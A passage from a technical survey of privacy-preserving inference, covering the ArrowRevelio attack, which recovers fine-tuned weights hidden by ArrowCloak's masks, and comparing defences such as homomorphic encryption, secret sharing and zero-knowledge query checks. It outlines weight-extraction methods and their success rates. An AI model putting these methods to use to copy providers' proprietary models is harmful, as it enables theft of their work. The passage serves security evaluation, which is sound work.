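A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) published such an attack, ArrowRevelio, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. It exploits the fact that every mask in a layer points along the same line, which is also what makes ArrowCloak fast.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose v in the example above is (0, 0, 10), and the provider adds 3v to the first disguised list and 2v to the second. The client now sees (0.2, 2, 33.8) and (1.55, 1.95, 20.05). Both arrows point almost straight along the third coordinate, so they no longer resemble the public ones. But if the client ignores that coordinate, (0.2, 2) still points nearly the same way as (0, 1), and (1.55, 1.95) nearly the same way as (3, 4).

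In practice, v doesn't line up with a single coordinate, so the client first has to find its direction. Liu and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of lists varies most. The mask stands out because v adds up many neurons' weights, so it is usually much longer than any one of them. In the three classifiers they measured, the estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

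They also proved that the direction gets easier to find as layers get wider, if the weights in v don't largely cancel out and the neurons' lists don't grow much longer. Everything other than the mask then shrinks relative to it at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons. A larger model would therefore not be safer just because of its size.

After removing the shared direction, the client matches the remaining parts to the public model and estimates each neuron's p and q. It uses the public weights only for these steps. The client builds the copy from the released weights, so the copy keeps the provider's fine-tuning changes, which are the valuable part.

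### How good the copies are

Liu and colleagues tested ArrowRevelio on six combinations of model and task. They gave it the public checkpoint (the saved weights the provider started from), the architecture and the disguised weights. Unlike ArrowMatch, it needed no queries to the private model and no training data.

| Model and task | Secret order recovered | Original's score | Copy's score | Agreement between their outputs |
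|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, jewelry images | 100% | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, emoji images | 100% | – | – | – |

The scores are accuracies, except for the polyp task, where they measure how well the predicted outline overlaps the correct one. Agreement corresponds to what Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity. The copy of the image classifier was 1.59 percentage points less accurate than the original, but it gave a different answer for about one image in 18.

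The image generators had no comparable score, so Liu and colleagues gave the original and the copy the same prompts and random starting points and compared the pictures. The copies scored 0.61 for jewelry and 0.85 for emoji on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match. The emoji pictures showed the same main subjects but differed in accessories and backgrounds. This is weaker evidence of copying than the classification results, even though the attack recovered the entire secret order in both cases.

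The attack is also fast. For BERT-Base, the whole procedure took about 12 seconds on one machine.

### Why the hardness argument failed

Like BAYHENN's designers, Wang and colleagues had based their security argument for ArrowCloak on the learning with errors problem. They wrote the relation between the public and disguised weights in the form of that problem, with the changes from fine-tuning as the errors.

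Liu and colleagues point out that this argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, Wang and colleagues would have to prove that anyone who could break it could also solve learning with errors. Writing a problem in the form of a hard one isn't enough, because some cases of a hard problem are easy, such as a Sudoku with one empty square.

The rewriting has other faults. It rounds each matrix separately and leaves the two sides of the equation on different scales. Its errors also depend on the same private weights as the rest of the equation, whereas those in the standard problem are drawn independently.

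Wang and colleagues supported the argument by checking that the fine-tuning changes followed a bell curve and were large enough. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the changes followed a bell curve in all 73 protected layers of BERT-Base but in only 1 of 48 in the image classifier. BERT-Base also passed both checks after rounding, but ArrowRevelio still recovered its entire secret order, so passing these checks doesn't protect the model.

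### Adding more mask directions

An obvious fix is to use several secret lists instead of one. The client then has to remove more directions, and it loses the part of the private weights that lies along them. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base. The last column compares the arithmetic needed to remove the masks with the arithmetic needed to run all the protected layers inside the trusted area.

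| Mask directions | Secret order recovered | Copy's agreement with the original | Cost of removing the masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the copy is useless. Its 48% accuracy on SST-2 is about what random guessing would give, since the task has only two possible answers. But the protected area then does as much arithmetic as if it ran the layers itself, so the provider gains nothing by using the graphics chip. These workloads are counted in operations, not measured in time, but they still suggest that few settings, if any, are both safe and fast.

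### Changing the keys and mixing the neurons

Wang and colleagues suggested periodically replacing ArrowCloak's keys, which are its secret numbers and orders. Zhou and colleagues found in September 2026 that this can make an attack easier. Each replacement gives the client another disguised version of the same weights, and comparing versions helps separate the weights from the masks. Keeping the keys fixed isn't safe either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

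Zhou and colleagues tested their attack on ArrowCloak and four earlier schemes, including LoRO. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues had found a statistical weakness in older disguises and proposed covering all the weights with a mask built from a few secret directions. Across ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the attack's copies averaged 90.3% accuracy against ArrowCloak and 90.6% against LoRO, compared with 91.1% for the unprotected weights and 62.5% for the public model alone. Like ArrowMatch, the attack used a small amount of labeled data. Each accuracy comes from a single run.

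They then proposed a disguise that mixes the inputs and combines the weights of two neurons in each released list. Against this scheme, their attack did no better on average than starting from the public model, but the results varied. For one model with half a billion parameters, the copy reached 66.9% on SST-2, compared with 51.2% from the public model alone.

The new scheme was about as fast as ArrowCloak. But Zhou and colleagues did not adapt their attack to it, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also resisted an older attack before anyone designed an attack specifically for it.

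Other recent work focuses on the same conflict between speed and security. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues write that schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the protected area often, while efficient schemes are insecure. They propose a new framework. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports a weakness in designs that save time by reusing precomputed secret noise.

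### Models without a public ancestor

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio both need a public model that is closely related to the private one. Liu and colleagues tested this requirement by giving ArrowRevelio the wrong GPT-2 checkpoint, which had the same architecture but was trained independently. It matched only 0.09% of the neurons, about what random guessing would achieve, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.8% on a task with two possible answers. Networks trained from different random starts don't have matching neurons in the same places, even when they perform the same task equally well.

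The client can usually tell whether it has the right ancestor. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between each neuron's best and second-best matches, which averaged 0.805 for the correct checkpoint and 0.009 for the independent one. They compared only these two candidates, so the test doesn't show how well the client could choose among many similar checkpoints.

If a provider trains its model from scratch and never publishes a related version, these two attacks have nothing to compare the weights with. Wang and colleagues write that ArrowCloak remains effective in that case and that simpler disguises may also be adequate, but they didn't test this. The failure with the wrong checkpoint shows only that one method of attack stops working, which doesn't establish that the disguise is secure. Part of Zhou and colleagues' attack, for example, compares disguised versions with each other and uses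 the public model only afterwards, to restore the original order and complete the copy.

Few providers train a large model from scratch, because it is so expensive. Training from scratch also wouldn't protect a client-aided server that shuffles its layer outputs, because Li and colleagues' attack on such systems works without a public model.

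## Protections other than shuffling, and what they cost

A client needs to know a layer's inputs and outputs to solve for its weights. Shuffling leaves all of these values visible. Other protections hide the values, restrict what the client can send, or mix the values together before the client sees them. Most of these protections are slower than shuffling, which is why designers chose to expose layer outputs.

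### Where the time goes

Earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues found that nonlinear steps take 75% to 90% of the time in secure Transformer inference. A linear layer usually needs two rounds of messages between the parties, while a nonlinear step needs dozens because the parties have to build it from many secure multiplications and comparisons. If the client computes the nonlinear step on plaintext values, two rounds are enough, even for softmax or GELU.

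These percentages also limit how much time exposing layer outputs can save. If nonlinear steps take 75% of the time, removing them makes inference 4 times as fast, and if they take 90%, 10 times as fast. Li and colleagues write that systems exposing layer outputs run tens of times faster, so part of that speedup must come from other differences between the systems.

A server that does everything under homomorphic encryption has a different bottleneck, called bootstrapping. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works in CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. The arithmetic wraps around at a number called the modulus, which starts at about 2¹⁴⁰⁰. The server reduces the modulus after multiplications to control errors. Once the modulus is down to about 2⁵⁰, the server has to bootstrap, which makes it large again, before it can continue.

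Suppose the modulus has shrunk to 10 and the hidden number is 7. Decryption might produce 37, which wraps around to 7. If the server only changes the modulus to 1,000, the 37 no longer wraps around, and the result is 37 instead of 7. The server therefore has to compute the remainder after division by 10 while the number is still encrypted. Taking a remainder is neither addition nor multiplication, so the server approximates it with a polynomial. It also has to rearrange the packed numbers before and after this step. These operations use up part of the modulus the server has just regained.

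Biswas and colleagues measured bootstrapping in Orion, a system that keeps everything encrypted, and found that it took 63% to 82% of the inference time. They compared it with SAFHIRE, which doesn't need bootstrapping, using one processor thread for each system and a connection of 1.25 megabytes per second for SAFHIRE:

| Network | Orion | SAFHIRE, 8 bits | SAFHIRE, 16 bits | Orion's accuracy | SAFHIRE's accuracy, 16 bits |
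|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 866.5 s | 114.0 s | 189.1 s | 91.70% | 90.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,253.9 s | 452.0 s | 739.3 s | 57.00% | 53.19% |
| ResNet-34 | 10,819.6 s | 3,164.0 s | 5,298.0 s | Too slow to measure | 70.16% |

SAFHIRE is fastest at 8 bits, but the published accuracy comparison covers only 12 and 16 bits. ResNet-34's accuracy had already fallen to 49.47% at 12 bits, so the 8-bit version may not be usable. On this network, SAFHIRE is 3.4 times as fast as Orion at 8 bits and about twice as fast at 16 bits. On ResNet-20, it is 7.6 times as fast at 8 bits and 4.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

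Biswas and colleagues also report a 54-fold speedup over Orion, but that compares SAFHIRE on 32 threads with Orion on one.

### Keeping everything encrypted

With full encryption, the client sends one encrypted input and receives one encrypted answer. The client has no layer outputs to read and no shares to alter, so attacks on layer outputs or hidden values don't apply.

The encryption's security proof mainly concerns the client's data. In *Cerium*, for example, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) promise confidentiality for the user's query and everything computed from it. Hiding the weights from the client is a separate requirement, because the client has the key and can read the small error in the final ciphertext. That error depends on the server's computation, so it may reveal information about the weights. Circuit privacy means that the client learns nothing beyond the answer, and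 the server usually has to add extra randomness to achieve it.

An attacker can still learn something about the weights from the model's final outputs. Biswas and colleagues point out that such extraction is possible in every kind of private inference, and Jayashankar and colleagues exclude it from their threat model. These attacks need far more queries than attacks on exposed layer outputs.

Full encryption has become much faster on specialized hardware. *NPUFHE* (2026) reports running ResNet-20 in 9.87 seconds on an Ascend AI chip, compared with 810.70 seconds on an ordinary processor. Each inference included 19 bootstraps. Accuracy was 92.21%, 0.20 percentage points below the unencrypted network's.

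Kim and colleagues cite an even faster result from Theodosian, a system that runs on Nvidia's B200 graphics processor. They also designed a custom chip, WHET, and simulated its performance, but did not build it.

| Fully encrypted ResNet-20 | Hardware | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Orion, measured by Biswas and colleagues | One processor thread | 866.5 s |
| Orion, measured by its designers | One thread on a different processor | 301 s |
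| *NPUFHE* | Ascend chip | 9.87 s |
| Theodosian | B200 graphics processor | 0.47 s |
| WHET, running Orion's version | Simulated custom chip | 0.033 s |

Without encryption, the same network takes about 0.002 seconds on one processor thread.

The two Orion measurements differ by a factor of nearly three, so comparing times from different papers can be misleading. *FHEON* (2025) reports another time for a fully encrypted ResNet-20, 403 seconds. SAFHIRE's measured advantage over Orion is more reliable because Biswas and colleagues ran both systems on the same machine.

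No such test exists for graphics processors. On an A100, SAFHIRE took 11.3 seconds to compute a ResNet-20 inference and another 14.4 seconds to exchange 18 megabytes over the slow connection. Theodosian's 0.47 seconds appears to cover only computation, so it should be compared with the 11.3 seconds, which is about 24 times as long. But Theodosian ran on a B200, a much newer processor, and Biswas and colleagues say custom code could make SAFHIRE faster.

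Full encryption took longer than SAFHIRE when both ran on the same processor thread. But with a modern graphics processor, a provider can now compute an encrypted answer from a small image classifier in under a second without exposing any layer outputs, so speed is no longer a strong reason to expose them for a network this small.

Some results measure how many images a server can process over time, not how long one user waits. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports 8.86 seconds per image for ResNet-20, averaged over a batch of 512. For a batch of 32, the average was 29.25 seconds per image, but the whole batch took 936 seconds.

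Larger networks are harder to run because encoding the weights for encrypted arithmetic makes them much larger. Kim and colleagues write that Orion creates hundreds of gigabytes of encoded data for ImageNet-sized images, more than their chip's memory could hold. Biswas and colleagues mention HyPHEN, a 2024 system that cut the time to run a fully encrypted ResNet-18 on ImageNet to tens of seconds on one graphics processor. They tested SAFHIRE on a graphics processor only with ResNet-20, so there is no direct comparison for larger images.

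Language models need even more memory. Jayashankar and colleagues report that BERT-Base needs 1.5 terabytes and Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, needs 112 terabytes. They reduced this about 100-fold by exploiting repetition in the encoded data. They ran BERT-Base on several graphics processors in 8.8 seconds, about nine times as fast as the previous best on such hardware. Llama3-8B took 43 seconds to process a prompt and produce the first token.

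PermLLM, which exposes shuffled values, generated text at about three seconds per token with a 6-billion-parameter model. The two results differ in model, hardware and stage of generation, so they don't give a reliable speed ratio. But a 43-second wait before the first word is too long for most conversations, and providers of language models have more reason to expose layer outputs than providers of small image classifiers.

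### Splitting every value between the client and server

GAZELLE, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 also reveal only the final answer, because they keep every layer output secret-shared. Their security proofs don't cover a malicious client that alters its shares.

These systems don't need bootstrapping, but they need many rounds of messages. GAZELLE can run a small image classifier in under a second once the parties have finished their preparations. Delphi moves more of the work into the preparation phase, which shortens the wait after the client supplies its input, but the parties still have to do that work beforehand.

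Kim and Lee note that these protocols use the bandwidth that shuffling was meant to save. They group the three systems with function secret sharing between servers that don't collude, but all three can run between just the client and the model's owner, so neither has to trust an additional server.

### Computing layer normalization privately

Li and colleagues propose a compromise for Transformers with less overhead. The client would still compute softmax and GELU in plaintext, but the parties would compute layer normalization under a secure protocol. The client would see only the inputs or only the outputs of each linear layer.

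In the feed-forward part of a Transformer, for example, the first linear layer gets its input from layer normalization and sends its output to GELU, so the client would see only the output. The second layer gets its input from GELU and sends its output towards the next layer normalization, so the client would see only the input. The client could no longer write the equations used in the attack on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, because each equation needs both a layer's input and its output.

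Hiding layer normalization adds relatively little overhead because its most demanding operation, a reciprocal square root, happens only once per token. In each Transformer layer of GPT-2, the two normalizations require two reciprocal square roots per token, while GELU is applied to 3,072 values per token. Li and colleagues expect only a slight increase in latency but report no timings.

They write that this would make weight recovery "impossible", but they don't prove or test this. Their argument shows only that the client can't solve for one layer at a time. The values the client sees still depend on the hidden weights, so a proof would have to show that the client can't learn the weights from them in some other way. The client could also still learn as much from the final answers as before.

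The proposal doesn't help SAFHIRE's image classifiers, which have no layer normalization. Their main nonlinear step is ReLU, which processes every value separately, so hiding it would bring back most of the overhead that SAFHIRE was designed to avoid.

### Checking what the client sends

A client can recover sorted columns by sending inputs with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. A server could try to reject such inputs. Kim and Lee say their theorem would not apply if clients had to prove that their queries were well formed, but none of the systems they examined requires this.

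The server can't inspect the client's values because they are encrypted, but the client could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they meet some condition without revealing them. Proving only that every value is in the permitted range wouldn't be enough, because 0 and 1 are both allowed. In SAFHIRE's first layer, for example, a picture that is black except for one pixel would pass.

In later layers, the server could require the client to prove that it applied the nonlinear step correctly to the values it received. If the server sent (3, −2), the client would have to return (3, 0) and couldn't substitute (1, 0). This would prevent the published attack on the middle layers, because the client could no longer choose their inputs directly.

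However, a client that follows the protocol would pass every check, and the attacks on GELU-Net and on shuffled Transformers both work for such a client. A system can therefore leak its weights even when Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't apply to it. The proofs also wouldn't limit what the client learns from final answers, since it could still choose the network's original input.

Such proofs also take a lot of memory and computing power when they cover a complete neural-network computation, according to Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026) in *PrivaDE*. (They are a different group from the one that attacked BAYHENN.) PrivaDE helps a model's owner decide how much to pay for someone else's data by scoring how useful that data would be for training. To make the proofs less demanding, it can check a random sample of the computation instead of all of it.

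The party doing the computation first commits to every intermediate value, so it can't change them later. The other party then chooses which inputs and layers to check. If a cheater tampers with every input, and the checker examines 2 of the network's 10 layers for each of 5 inputs, Wong and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the chance of detection is at least 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Sampling works well for PrivaDE because tampering with a few inputs has little effect on the overall score. It is less suited to protecting weights, because a client learns something from every altered request it sends before the server catches it. But stealing weights takes many requests. With fixed shuffle orders, recovering the sorted columns of ResNet-20's widest layers takes 577 requests per layer. If the server checked each request with 1% probability and every check caught any tampering, a client would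 have about a 0.3% chance of finishing one of these layers undetected.

On average, the server would catch the client after about 100 requests. But several clients could split the requests among themselves, and a banned client might return under another name. This calculation suggests that occasional checks could deter some attacks, but a complete system would still need to be tested.

### Mixing values with a secret linear transformation

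Kim and Lee also suggest applying a secret linear transformation that makes a layer output look random to anyone without the key. Shuffling is a linear transformation that only reorders the values, while a more general one combines them, so the client no longer sees the original values in any order.

ReLU doesn't work correctly on mixed values. Suppose a server replaces the layer output (5, −2) with the sum and difference of its two values, (3, 7). ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged because they are positive. When the server reverses the mixing, it gets (5, −2) instead of the correct result, (5, 0).

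PrivaDE avoids this problem by mixing the values after a nonlinear step. The model's owner divides the network into three blocks, the first of which ends with the first nonlinear step. The model's owner and the data's owner compute this first block together under a secure protocol. The protocol multiplies the result z by a secret invertible matrix M and gives Mz to the data's owner.

The data owner runs the middle block in the clear, and the model's owner runs the last one. If W is the original weight matrix of the middle block's first layer, the data owner receives WM⁻¹ instead and computes

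WM⁻¹ · Mz = Wz

The mixing cancels out, and the rest of the network works normally, but the data owner now has the weights of the middle block. The secret matrix is meant to protect only the first block, though it also makes it harder for the data owner to combine the middle block with the early layers of a public model or to pool results with other data owners.

Wong and colleagues prove that PrivaDE is secure against malicious parties, except for a list of permitted leaks. These leaks let the data owner learn the first block's mixed output, the middle block's weights and output, and the final score. The theorem doesn't limit how much this information reveals about the first block.

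They propose that the model's owner test this by training a replacement for the first block with a limited number of queries, then measuring how much accuracy the whole network loses. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which successful extraction typically took around 10,000 queries, and they consider a much smaller limit safer. But that number comes from particular attacks and is not a proven minimum. Query limits can also be misleading for convolutions, as they were in GELU-Net.

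Multiplying an output by a secret matrix leaves all zeros as zeros, and doubling the output doubles the result, so the values don't look random in the strict sense that Kim and Lee describe. Secret sharing hides these patterns by adding a new random number to each value, but the client then can't compute the nonlinear step by itself.

PrivaDE reveals less through its final output than an ordinary prediction service does, because the data owner sees only one score for the whole dataset instead of the model's predictions. That score is enough for someone selling data, but not for a client who wants a diagnosis or a translation.

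*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also saves time by giving up some model confidentiality. The client runs the network itself, and PrivDNN encrypts only the most important neurons, which reduces running time by up to 97% but leaves the other weights unencrypted.
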